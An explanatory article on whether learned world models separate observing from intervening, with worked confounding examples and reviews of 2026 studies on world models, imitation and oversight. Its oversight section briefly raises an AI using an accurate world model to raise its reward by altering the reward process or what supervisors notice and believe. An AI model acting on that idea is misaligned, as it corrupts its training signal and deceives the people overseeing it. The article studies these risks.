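# Do learned world models distinguish intervening from observing, and why does it matter for overseeing AI?

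## What is the difference between observing and intervening?

A world model is whatever part of a trained AI system predicts how the system's surroundings will change. It may be a separate module, or implicit in a language model or in the part of a system that chooses actions. The idea goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting. The term is now used loosely. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* generates photorealistic worlds from text and image prompts, which a user can explore and change in real time. A robot's world model may produce no pictures, only a prediction of where its gripper will be next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.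 Kori and Russo (2026) write in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that the phrase "often names an ambition more than a well-specified object".

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it has seen. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, writes a policy as a map from history to action. A world model that an agent can plan with maps history and a candidate action to an outcome. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) separates "action-conditioned" models, which take the current action as an input, from "action-unconditioned" ones, which predict the next observation without it. An action-unconditioned model has to average over the actions that agents in its training data tended to take, so it cannot compare one action with another.

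The question "what happens when someone does a?" has two readings, so a model needs more than the action as an input. An observational prediction, written P(y | a), is the probability of outcome y given that a happened, whatever caused it. An interventional prediction, written P(y | do(a)), is the probability of y when something outside the usual process sets a, so that a carries no evidence about its usual causes. A network trained on recordings learns observational predictions by default, but an agent deciding what to do needs interventional ones. The two can differ on whether an action helps or harms.

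### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severe cases and half mild. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the drug and 30% without it. Among mild cases the rates are 90% and 70%. The drug therefore adds 20 percentage points in both groups. The hospital's records look like this:

| | Took the drug | Of whom recovered | Did not take it | Of whom recovered |
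|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 450 | 225 (50%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Mild (500) | 50 | 45 (90%) | 450 | 315 (70%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 270 (54%) | 500 | 330 (66%) |

Anyone who reads only the bottom row will think the drug costs 12 points of recovery. The trouble is that 450 of the 500 people who took it were severely ill to begin with. As probabilities:

P(recovery | drug) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

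P(recovery | no drug) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66

The weights 0.9 and 0.1 in the upper line are the shares of severe and mild cases among patients who took the drug. (They match the doctors' prescribing rates only because the two groups happen to be the same size.)

If the hospital gives the drug to everyone, 250 of the 500 severe cases and 450 of the 500 mild cases recover, a total of 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. If it gives the drug to no one, 150 severe and 350 mild cases recover, a total of 500, or 50%.

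P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50

An insurer who learns from a file that a patient took the drug, and knows nothing else, should forecast a 54% chance of recovery. But someone deciding whether to prescribe the drug should not rely on that figure.

Severity is a confounder, a variable that influences both an action and its outcome and so makes the two predictions differ. The same reversal appears in real records. Lopez-Paz (2016), in *From Dependence to Causation*, describes two treatments for kidney stones, each used on 350 patients. Treatment A succeeded in 78% of cases and treatment B in 83%, yet A did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Large stones are harder to treat, and 263 of A's patients had them, against 80 of B's. When Lopez-Paz reweights both treatments to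 the same mix of stone sizes, A's success rate is about 83% and B's is about 78%. This correction assumes that only stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the result, which can't be confirmed from these figures.

Confounding can also exaggerate a real benefit. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (Lattimore and Ong, 2018) gives the example of preschool. Richer parents are more likely to send their children to preschool, and their children are more likely to finish high school whether or not they attend, so a plain comparison of graduation rates makes preschool look more effective than it is.

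### The do-operator and the adjustment formula

The usual way to make all this exact is a structural causal model. In the definition that Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, gives, such a model contains background variables, whose causes lie outside it, and a probability distribution over them. It also contains a set of observed variables, each with a function that fixes its value from its direct causes. For the hospital:

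- severity = a coin flip
- drug = a function of severity and of chance in the doctor's decision
- recovery = a function of drug, severity and luck

The operator do(a) replaces the function that normally sets the action with the constant a and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. P(y | do(a)) is the probability of y in this altered model. In the hospital example, do(drug) removes the doctors' prescribing habits from the model. Severity still affects recovery, but it no longer affects who takes the drug.

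A small simulation by Lopez-Paz shows the same surgery with numbers. It draws z at random with mean zero, then computes x = 5z and y = x + 5z. If someone observes x = 1, then z must be 0.2, so y is 2. Setting x to 1 instead leaves z unchanged, with a mean of zero, so y averages 1.

The hospital's model also yields a general formula. Write u for severity, a for the treatment and y for recovery. The joint probability of all three splits into one factor per variable:

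P(u, a, y) = P(u) P(a | u) P(y | a, u)

The middle factor describes how doctors choose. An intervention removes it, and Lattimore and Ong point out that this dropping of factors can serve as the very definition of a causal link. Summing what remains over u gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(a)) = Σᵤ P(y | a, u) P(u)

The observational prediction, by the ordinary rules of probability, is

P(y | a) = Σᵤ P(y | a, u) P(u | a)

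The observational and interventional sums differ only in their weights. The observational sum weights each kind of patient by how common it is among those who received treatment a, while the interventional sum uses how common it is among all patients. For the drug, severe cases have a weight of 0.9 in the observational sum and 0.5 in the interventional sum, and this difference in weighting explains the entire gap between 54% and 70%.

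A randomised trial makes the two sets of weights, P(u | a) and P(u), equal. If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, treatment doesn't depend on severity, so the raw comparison is correct. The adjustment formula gives the same answer from ordinary records, but only if they include the confounder. Lattimore and Ong stress that observational data alone cannot rule out an unmeasured confounder.

### When recordings are good enough

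For a world model, the history of what the agent has seen plays the role of the patient's chart. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, gives a short proof that the observational and interventional forecasts of the next state are the same under a few assumptions. The main one is that, given the history, nothing hidden influences both the recorded action and what happens next. Hidden causes of the next state are harmless if whoever chose the recorded actions used only the history that the model also receives. The action then adds no information about those causes beyond what is in the history, so both forecasts give them the same weights. A model trained on patients' charts would therefore forecast correctly if the doctors had judged severity only from those charts, but confounding would return if they had also looked at the patient's face and the chart omitted what they saw. Kori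 and Russo list much the same conditions and say that without them an action-conditioned forecast is "only a predictive conditional".

One of the other conditions, action support (which statisticians call positivity), is that the data contain every relevant action in every relevant situation. If the doctors had given the drug to all 500 severe cases, the records would include no untreated severe patients. The 30% in the example could not be estimated from those records, though a neural network asked about that case would still output a number.

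*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) shows how little constrains that number. Suppose the data contain only one action for each situation. Then for any predictor that uses the action, there is another that ignores it and fits the data exactly as well, because the situation alone determines which action occurred. Training error can't distinguish them, though a particular network might still favor the correct predictor because of its design or earlier training. More data of the same kind does not solve the general problem. Yu constructs a family of environments in which every learner limited to observational data does badly in the worst case.

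### What it can mean for a network to "distinguish" the two

*Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "intervention awareness" for an agent's ability to distinguish observational transitions from transitions under do(a). The term covers at least three abilities, and evidence for any one is weak evidence for the others.

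A network may answer questions about interventions correctly. For example, if a language model is given the hospital's table and asked what would happen if everybody took the drug, it answers 70%. This is the sort of knowledge a statistics student has, and a system can have it without using it when it acts.

A network's forecasts for its own actions may be interventional, meaning that when the system feeds a candidate action into its world model, the resulting probability equals P(y | do(a)). The network does not need a concept of causation for this. With enough data, a next-state predictor trained on randomly chosen actions learns these probabilities by curve-fitting. But a predictor trained on the hospital's records without the severity column will output 54% for the drug, even if a language model attached to it can explain confounding well.

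Finally, a network may represent which events it caused. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes something like this in animals. Neural circuits, present even in fairly simple organisms, let the brain damp down sensations produced by its own movements, so that what remains is more likely to come from outside. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) proposes a measure for small neural networks called "agency gain". It compares two predictors that are identical except that only one is told the network's action, and subtracts the informed predictor's squared error from the other's. A positive gain alone does not show that the action caused what followed. Even if the hospital's drug were inert, knowing who took it would improve forecasts of recovery, because it reveals who was severely ill. The paper therefore adds a test in which the experimenters disconnect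 the action from the world and check whether the informed predictor's error rises sharply.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that language models with further training as assistants are far more certain about the next word when they read text they wrote themselves. Their entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads probability across possible next words, was three to four times lower than on text from elsewhere. In the Llama model they tested before and after that training, the original version showed almost no difference between its own text and other models' text. Some trace of authorship evidently affects the trained models' predictions. This result does not establish whether those models also avoid self-delusion, the error of treating one's own output as evidence about facts it could not have reflected.

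Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also use "intervene" to mean changing activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes activation patching, in which researchers run the network on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies this to a network that classifies sounds, patching its modules separately and tracking the scores for "vacuum cleaner" and "rain". This follows Pearl's logic, but the variable being set is inside the network. Such an experiment can show that an activation affects the sound classifier's output, even though the classifier has no actions and predicts no consequences.

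Both uses can appear in one experiment, where experimenters intervene on a model's activations to test whether it keeps track of its own acts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the experimenters put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's reply, the model afterwards called it an accident. When they also injected the activation pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as intended.

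### Why it matters for oversight

People, or systems acting for them, oversee an AI system by checking and correcting what it does, and this can go wrong whether or not the system's world model distinguishes intervening from observing. In many safeguards, the system proposes an action, a world model predicts the consequences, and a filter blocks the action if they look harmful. With a confounded model, the filter would block the hospital's drug, and it could also pass a dangerous action because careful operators had only ever taken it in safe conditions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a plausible predicted future doesn't establish that the model follows the action faithfully or that its forecasts are useful for decisions. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), which studies planning with video models, has to assume from the start that the observational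 and interventional forecasts agree. Correct forecasts remove this problem but allow another, because a system's surroundings include the process that computes its reward and the people who supervise it. A model that accurately predicts what the system's actions cause can therefore also predict which actions would raise the reward by changing that process, or would change what the supervisors notice and believe.

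## Can a network learn what actions do from data it only watched?

Whether a world model correctly forecasts the effects of a system's own actions depends first on whether its training data determine those effects. Yu shows that recordings can fail to do so in two ways, and that adding more recordings of the same kind fixes neither. The proofs assume the learner knows the exact distribution of histories, actions and outcomes, so these failures don't result from too little data or poor training.

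### Two gaps that more recordings cannot fill

The simpler gap is a lack of action support. If a demonstrator always takes action 0, the recordings are the same whatever action 1 would have done.

The other gap arises when the demonstrator could see a variable that the recordings omit. Suppose a fair coin comes up 0 or 1, and the demonstrator looks at it and takes the action with the same number. The outcome might copy the action, or it might copy the coin, in which case the action does nothing. Either way, half the recordings show action 0 with outcome 0, and half show action 1 with outcome 1. But if someone sets the action to 1 without looking at the coin, the outcome is always 1 in the first case and 1 only half the time in the second. This gap remains even though the recordings have action support, with plenty of examples of both actions.

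To put a price on this ignorance, Yu uses a problem with one situation, one decision and a score equal to the outcome:

- The demonstrator always takes action 0, which always scores 1/2.
- In an environment called M₊, action 1 would score 1. In an environment called M₋, it would score 0.
- Both environments yield the same recordings: action 0, score 1/2, every time.

A learner that sees only these recordings must arrive at the same policy in both environments. Let p be the probability that this policy takes action 1. Its regret is the best achievable average score minus its own average score:

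In M₊: 1 − [p + (1 − p)/2] = (1 − p)/2

In M₋: 1/2 − (1 − p)/2 = p/2

The two regrets add up to 1/2 whatever p is, so the larger is at least 1/4. A learner that flips a fair coin to choose between the actions has a regret of 1/4 in both environments. An imitator copies the demonstrator, so p = 0, and its regret is zero in M₋ and 1/2 in M₊. Trying action 1 once reveals which environment the learner is in, so a learner that does this can have zero regret from then on in either environment.

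That zero doesn't count any loss from the trial itself, because Yu gives the learner the trial's result before the learner picks a policy. In M₋ the trial scores 0. If that score stood for a wrecked robot or a dead patient, the demonstrator's habit of avoiding action 1 would seem sensible, and the recordings would contain nothing about the action whose outcome most needs predicting.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) cites a 2021 result by Xia and colleagues that even arbitrarily expressive networks cannot, in general, recover the effects of interventions from observational data alone.

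### When watching is enough

Yu also states precisely the three conditions under which the observational prediction equals the interventional one. Here h is the history, and Y(a) is the outcome that would follow if someone set the action to a.

- Consistency: whenever the recorded action is a, the recorded outcome is Y(a). This would fail if "took the drug" covered two different doses.
- Conditional exchangeability: among cases with the same history, Y(a) is independent of the action that was actually taken.
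- Positivity, or action support: P(a | h) is above zero for every history and action in question.

The equality then follows in one line:

P(y | h, do(a)) = P(Y(a) = y | h) = P(Y(a) = y | h, a) = P(y | h, a)

The first step uses the definition of Y(a), the next uses exchangeability, and the last uses consistency. Positivity ensures that the quantities conditioned on a are defined.

In the hospital, exchangeability holds only if the history includes severity. The records are enough to check action support, by counting how often doctors chose each treatment, but these counts can't confirm exchangeability. Choosing actions at random ensures exchangeability, both in clinical trials and in a robot's training data.

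A recent theorem looks like a counterexample to this. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) consider a network that forecasts many measured quantities from their past values. (A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models.) They prove that a past value is a direct cause of a later one exactly when the forecast is sensitive to it, meaning that the average squared derivative of the later value's log-probability with respect to the past value is above zero.

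The proof's causal conclusions depend on its assumptions. Every cause must act with a delay of at least one time step, so that the order of events determines the direction of each causal arrow. The window of past values must include all the direct causes, and influences must not cancel exactly. Hidden variables are allowed only if they create no dependence between a quantity and something that isn't its cause, and most of the paper assumes that there are no hidden common causes. With severity missing from the hospital's records, even a drug that does nothing would, if given on Monday, help to forecast Friday's recoveries, and the method would draw a false arrow from the drug to recovery.

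Wang and colleagues acknowledge that any model that fits the conditional distribution could replace the transformer, so "inherently" is too strong. In their simulations, the networks produced more spurious links as the number of hidden variables grew. To address this, they passed the network's graph to an older algorithm designed for hidden variables.

### Predicting the future first

Some robot controllers predict a future first, such as a short video of an arm lifting a cup, and then infer the action that goes with it. They are known as world-action models, and it is tempting to think that such a controller must know what actions do. But suppose it learns perfectly from demonstrations and draws its futures from the distribution it learned. It then takes each action exactly as often as the recordings do:

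Σᵧ P(y | h) P(a | h, y) = Σᵧ P(a, y | h) = P(a | h)

The hospital's figures, without the severity column, illustrate this. Of the 1,000 patients, 600 recovered, and 270 of those (45%) had taken the drug. Of the 400 who did not recover, 230 (57.5%) had taken it. A controller that draws "recovered" 60% of the time and then infers a treatment from the outcome it drew prescribes the drug with probability 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.575 = 0.5, the same rate as the doctors.

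If the designers made the controller always imagine a recovery, Yu's equality would no longer apply, but the result could be worse. Only 45% of recovered patients had taken the drug, so this controller would prescribe a helpful drug less often than the doctors did. If it also had data on severity, it would prescribe the drug to severe cases slightly more often than the doctors did, because 94% of severe patients who recovered had taken it, compared with 90% of all severe patients, though the 94% mostly reflects the doctors' habits.

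The controller may still have learned enough to compare actions properly. Dividing P(a, y | h) by P(a | h) gives P(y | h, a), which a planner could use to compare actions if the three conditions hold. The problem is how these controllers use what they have learned. Yu also acknowledges that predicting futures can have practical benefits, such as letting a controller learn from large amounts of video.

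An imitator can also fall short of its demonstrator. In the coin example, an imitator that cannot see the coin learns to take each action half the time, so its actions have the right frequencies but no longer match the coin. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a graphical criterion that, if met, shows that an imitator can match an expert. In its simulation, a method built on the criterion matched the expert, while plain behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's recorded choices, did not. To apply the criterion, someone has to supply a diagram of what influences what.

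### What networks pick when two features always agree

Yu's results concern the worst case, so they leave open what trained networks do. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit and then tests it on images.

The proof takes two causal models that fit the data equally well but disagree on a share d of the interventions under consideration. A learner has the same data whichever model is true, so it gives the same answers. Wherever the models disagree, those answers must contradict at least one of them. The learner's error rates against the two models therefore add up to at least d, and at least one is d/2 or higher. This lower bound depends on which combinations of values the data cover, so adding more examples of combinations already in the data does not lower it.

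In the experiment, each image contains three handwritten digits. One of them, called the pointer, selects the left of the other two if it is below 5 and the right otherwise. The correct label depends on whether the selected digit is 5 or more. Digits of 5 or more have reddish ink and smaller ones have greenish ink, so a network can get every label right using either shape or colour.

Khanzadeh and colleagues trained standard image networks on these pictures and then edited one digit at a time, either recolouring it or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The table gives the share of edited images on which a network's label did not match the shapes. In two of the three versions of the training data, a small share of digits were given a random colour.

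| Training images | Hue always matches size | 1% of hues random | 10% of hues random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.4% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| 3,000 | 26.3% | 25.5% | 16.1% |
| 10,000 | 26.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% |
| 30,000 | 26.3% | 18.2% | 4.5% |
| 60,000 | 26.5% | 13.3% | 3.2% |

When hue always matched size, the networks learned to use colour. Their error rate on the edits was almost exactly 26.6%, the share of edits on which the colour rule and the shape rule give different labels, and sixty times more data made no difference. This outcome did not follow from the proof, since a network that used shapes would have fitted the images just as well. The networks presumably used colour because it is easier to pick up.

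The random hues work like a small randomised trial within the data, since for those digits the colour carries no information about size. The number of such digits seems to matter more than their share of the data. With three digits per image, 1% of hues in 30,000 images and 10% in 3,000 images both give about 900 randomly coloured digits, and the error rates are 18.2% and 16.1%. With about 300 such digits, the error rates are 23.7% and 22.6%. So rare exceptions can correct a network if the dataset is large enough to contain many of them, at least in a task this simple.

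Ordinary testing on new images with matching colours would not have revealed the problem. The colour readers trained on 60,000 images made no errors on these images, while the networks that had seen 10% random hues misclassified 0.4% of them.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also considered an auditor who wants to know which features a trained network uses. A log of 3,000 ordinary images was not enough to distinguish networks that use colour from networks that use shape. Their procedure instead edited the images, choosing edits for which the remaining explanations predicted different outputs. After an average of 13.6 edits per image, it could predict the network's output to within 0.05 for every permitted edit up to a set size.

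This guarantee holds only if the true explanation is among those the auditor considers. Three networks had a bypass around an internal unit that every candidate explanation relied on. When the audit covered changes to that unit as well as image edits, and allowed larger changes, 97% of the runs on these networks ended in a false guarantee, because the procedure never tests a point that all its candidates agree on. Twenty randomly chosen checks exposed 69% of the false guarantees.

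### Learning to experiment by watching experiments

One informative intervention can resolve a causal question that recordings leave unanswered, so an agent may gain more from learning how to experiment than from learning the results of past experiments. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration. The researchers trained a network with a running memory using reinforcement learning, which improves a system through trial and error with rewards. Every episode had a new causal graph of five variables, one of them hidden. The agent had four steps to gather information. Then the environment set one variable to −5, and the agent had to pick the variable that would now have the highest value.

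Agents that could set variables themselves did better than agents that could only look at cases where a chosen variable happened to have an unusual value. The advantage was marginally significant across all test graphs (p = 0.06), but clear on those where a hidden variable confounded the variable in the question (p = 0.00001), as the theory predicts.

The agents that could only observe also beat the best possible score from correlations alone. However, their training rewards came from real interventions, and links could run only from earlier variables in a fixed list to later ones, so the direction of a link was never in doubt. These two facts help explain the apparent conflict with Yu's theorem.

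Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent without trial and error in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. The agent only watched an expert and learned to predict the expert's next action. Kosoy and colleagues had tried behaviour cloning on a related problem in 2022, and it had performed poorly.

Each episode again had a new graph over variables A to E, and this time the order of the variables was random. The expert set each variable once, to 4 or −4, and saw all the values before and after. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and took the best single action.

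In the training graphs, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though a common cause could make them correlated. In the test graphs, E depended most strongly on D, and the best action was to set D or a variable that affected E through D. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so it couldn't treat a link from D to E as one it had already seen between other variables. It still earned close to the maximum reward.

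An agent could also earn a high reward by following cruder rules, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with four of them. One rule repeats the action that was followed by the highest target value. Another picks the intervention that moved the target most, and flips its sign if the target fell. The other two use only correlations. Both choose the variable with the steepest regression slope, but only one of them controls for the other variables. The agent agreed with the expert significantly more often than with any of these rules. The gap was narrower when all the relationships were linear, because correlations are more informative in that case.

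Further tests showed what the result depends on:

- Intervening at test time. Agents did much worse when they had no exploration phase, in training or in testing, or when they could only watch the variables during it. This was true even on graphs like those in training. Watching was still better than nothing.
- Variety in training. The main experiment used 1,277 graph structures. With 428, agents handled the new link less well, and with 195 they did poorly and overfitted.

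In another experiment, the agent also learned to choose which variables to test based on a cue. The cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, and the agent tested each of those five once and left the others alone, even when it had never seen the expert test that set of five.

In a harder, visual game, agents earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in colour, shape or texture, depending on which attribute counted. They had a wand for changing objects to find out which one it was. Agents learned this much better if they also had to predict sentences explaining the results.

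Lampinen and colleagues then made the rewarded object unique in shape, colour and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and the same held for colour and texture.

They also gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had trained only on predicting the next word. Its prompt held four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered, and the test was a case where the third mattered. Chinchilla succeeded if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, most reliably with both. They had chosen the best of ten candidate prompts, judged on the two familiar features. Performance dropped drastically when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting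 on finding the answer and texture was the third feature. Chinchilla is far weaker than current models, so its failures are a poor guide to theirs. But its success shows that training on next-word prediction can be enough for a model to learn a strategy for experimenting.

### Why both results hold

Yu's theorems are consistent with what Lampinen and colleagues found, and one theorem predicts part of it. A perfect imitator behaves exactly like its demonstrator if the demonstrator used only information in the recorded history. The expert in the five-variable task meets this condition because it chooses its experiments without knowing the graph, then acts on results that the imitator can also see. So the imitator copies the expert's practice of experimenting, and it learns what it needs to know about a new graph from its own interventions. If the expert had known each graph in advance and gone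 straight to the best action, the recordings would have contained no experiments to copy.

The theorem doesn't explain how the agent handled the link from D to E. No training episode showed E responding to a change in D, so an imitator that ignored such a response would have fitted the expert's choices equally well. More than one rule also fit the digit networks' training data, and they learned the one based on colour. Agents trained on 1,277 graph structures learned the useful rule, but those trained on 195 mostly did not. In both studies, more varied training data made networks more likely to learn the rule their designers wanted.

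Language models train on text that, like the expert's recordings, includes interventions and their results. Lampinen and colleagues point to scientific articles and accounts of debugging, which also give the reasons for the interventions. They note that the data in a paper "do not become observational" just because someone reads the paper instead of writing it. They still expect systems that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies than those that only watch.

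## Do next-state predictors respond to the action or to the habits of whoever chose it?

An action-conditioned world model receives the action as an input, whereas an imitator has to predict it. The training data are logged trajectories, which are sequences of states (or camera images) with the action that some driver, operator or program took at each step. The network predicts the next state from the current state and the recorded action, and training reduces the squared difference between that prediction and the recorded next state. Later, a planner feeds in actions of its own choosing and compares the predictions.

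### How a model comes to ignore the action

Nothing in this procedure forces the network to use the action. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, give a formula for what it may learn instead. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability of next state s′ after action a in state s, and let π(a | s) be how often the logged policy chose a there. Averaging over the policy's choices gives

T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)

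The action no longer appears on the left, so T^π describes what usually happens next when this policy chooses the actions. Where the policy nearly always makes the same choice, a network that outputs T^π fits the log almost as well as one that has learned T.

Here is an invented example. A log holds 1,000 recordings of a driver approaching a red light at 40 km/h. In 990 of them the driver brakes, and a second later the car is doing 20 km/h. In the other 10 the driver accelerates to 50 km/h. The best forecast that ignores the pedals is

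0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 50 = 20.3 km/h

This prediction is wrong by only 0.3 km/h in 990 of the recordings. But if a planner uses the network to predict what will happen if the car accelerates at the red light, the prediction is still 20.3 km/h, and a safety filter that relied on it would allow the acceleration. The same network might predict the effects of the pedals correctly on an open road, where the driver uses both, so a test there would not reveal the fault.

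Because of the ten exceptions, the log contains the right answer, and better training might extract it. Without them, the log would lack action support.

Hidden confounding is a different problem. Suppose that on all ten occasions a police officer stopped the cross traffic and waved the driver through, so none ended in a crash, but the log omits the officer. A model that relies heavily on the pedal inputs will then predict that accelerating at a red light is safe.

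Slow-changing scenes also weaken the incentive to use the action. In *AD-WM*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider a predictor that repeats the current state as its forecast. Its error is the average squared change from one step to the next, which is small if most of the image stays still. But this predictor gives every candidate plan the same score, so a planner can't choose between them.

### Familiar actions in unfamiliar situations

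Nam and colleagues trained models on recordings from four simulated tasks and tested them on eight new tasks with the same physics. In Push-T, one of the training tasks, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a marked position, so it heads towards the block whenever the two are far apart. In Avoid-T, one of the new tasks, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. The new tasks combined positions and actions in ways that were rare in training, but statistical checks confirmed that the positions and actions were individually common.

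Five of the models worked from images. Three others received the true positions and angles from the simulator, so they didn't have to interpret images. The table gives the percentage of trials in which a planner reached its goal using two of the image models and one of the true-state models.

| Task | LeWorldModel (images) | Sensorimotor World Model (images) | Transformer given true state |
|---|---|---|---|
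| Push-T (training task) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 100 |
| Stack-T: lay the block across the target | 46.0 | 32.0 | 70.7 |
| Anti-goal: push the block away from the target | 56.7 | 50.7 | 81.3 |
| Insert-Peg (training task) | 26.7 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Avoid-Peg: move around the box without touching the peg | 28.0 | 74.0 | 92.0 |
| Extract-Peg: pull the peg out | 6.0 | 24.0 | 16.7 |

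LeWorldModel collapsed on Avoid-T, but the true-state model, trained on the same behaviour, succeeded every time. This suggests that much of LeWorldModel's failure there probably comes from how it encodes unfamiliar images rather than from learned habit. The tasks that involve pushing or gripping are better evidence of a fault in the predicted dynamics, because performance fell even with the true state. On Stack-T, the true-state model's one-step error was 476 times its error on Push-T, although the Push-T error was tiny.

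To look for the action-ignoring predictor more directly, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, swapped the recorded action for others from a fixed set, and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. It changed less in states where the goal left the expert little choice, such as when the agent was approaching the block in Push-T. The formula predicts this, but the result isn't proof, because an action may really have less effect in some states than in others, and the researchers say that low sensitivity does not necessarily mean a wrong forecast.

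The two image models in the table share an encoder and predictor design, but the Sensorimotor World Model is also trained to infer which action led from one state to the next. This extra training may explain why it handled Avoid-T. It did no better than LeWorldModel on the two new tasks that involve pushing the block.

### Training a model to tell actions apart

Qiu and colleagues apply the same idea to the forecast. During training, an extra network has to recover the action from the current state and the *predicted* next state. If the predictor ignores the action, the extra network can't recover it, and training adjusts the predictor. The researchers also have the predictor output only the change in state, so it doesn't have to reproduce whatever stays the same.

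In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, starting with the gripper away from the cube, success rose from 3.7% with LeWorldModel to 52.0%. Most of the gain came from predicting only the change, which reached 34.7% without any action recovery. On a real robot arm, the number of successful attempts to pick up and place objects rose from 19 out of 45, with an existing model that had the same image encoder and training data, to 32 out of 45. The order of these trials was not randomised.

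Ordinary prediction error did not identify the models that would control poorly. Of the five variants compared on the cube task, LeWorldModel had the lowest error on recorded transitions and the worst control, while the full new model had the highest error and nearly the best control. (Each model's error is in its own internal units, so the comparison is loose.) Success was associated with whether the 30 plans that a model rated best, out of 300, included one that would have worked well. How well a model ranked all 300 was a poor guide to success.

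Recovering the action provides little training signal when the history already makes the action predictable, as *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (Lee, Suh and Lee, 2026) shows for the usual squared-error version. Let V_H be the error of the best guess at the action from the history alone. Seeing the next state can reduce that error by at most V_H. At the red light, with braking coded as 0 and accelerating as 1, V_H is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. So a network gains almost nothing from preserving information about the action in the situations where it is most likely to ignore the action.

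Their alternative trains the network to pick out the action taken from a set of others that the logged policy might plausibly have chosen given the same history. This also rewards information that squared error misses. For example, if the next state reveals the size of a movement command but not its sign, the average command is still zero, so regression gains nothing, but the network can rule out candidates of the wrong size. Across five tasks and two planners, average success was 60.8% with this method, 53.9% with regression and 51.5% with neither. At the red light, though, most of the candidates would be "brake", and if the driver had always braked, the network would have no different actions to tell apart.

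Collecting the missing combinations is a more direct remedy, if a simulator is available. *OnlineWM* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a video world model that fails to tilt the view when told to "look up" during a walk, because its training data seldom show someone looking up while walking. The researchers connected an 8-billion-parameter video model to 32 running copies of Minecraft and, from each state, ran eight randomly chosen action sequences in the game. The system then chose one of the eight for further training, pairing visually hard scenes with easier actions and easy scenes with harder ones. An extra loss pushed the model's output away from what a different action had produced from the same state.

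| Training | Combined action accuracy |
|---|---|
| None in the simulator | 24.0% |
| Simulator, random selection | 35.6% |
| Simulator, active selection | 39.3% |
| Active selection and the additional loss | 42.5% |

The largest improvement came from simulator data with no special selection, although some of that gain may reflect the model getting used to Minecraft. The trained model also followed "up" commands better on images from outside the game, in the examples Miao and colleagues show. But it still got fewer than half of the combined actions right on the difficult Minecraft test scenes.

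### Effects on the wrong objects

A model can respond to the action and still mispredict what the action changes. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, address this by saving a simulator's complete state and running the simulator forward from it twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, such as doing nothing. Both runs have the same starting state and the same random noise, so any difference between them is an effect of the action. They train the network to predict this difference as well as the outcomes.

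They first examined where an action enters the model, using a synthetic system of four objects in a ring and three irrelevant variables. An action pushed one object, and the push spread around the ring. In training, a hidden context gave the irrelevant variables a 0.95 correlation with the action, which the test data reversed. One network, which had to route each action into a single variable, chose an irrelevant one in every test case, and training on the difference between runs did not help. The network found the right object in 99.95% of cases once it also trained on which variable responded first, though the researchers changed another setting at the same time.

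This did not stop the network from predicting effects on the irrelevant variables. Also training it on the paths along which effects spread nearly eliminated these false predictions, but made its forecasts of the action's direct effect less accurate. In a version of Push-T where the model receives the true positions, the falsely predicted effects were about 9,000 times smaller in the best model than in one trained on ordinary recordings. The models' ordinary prediction errors differed by at most 2%, so they would have scored almost the same on a standard accuracy test.

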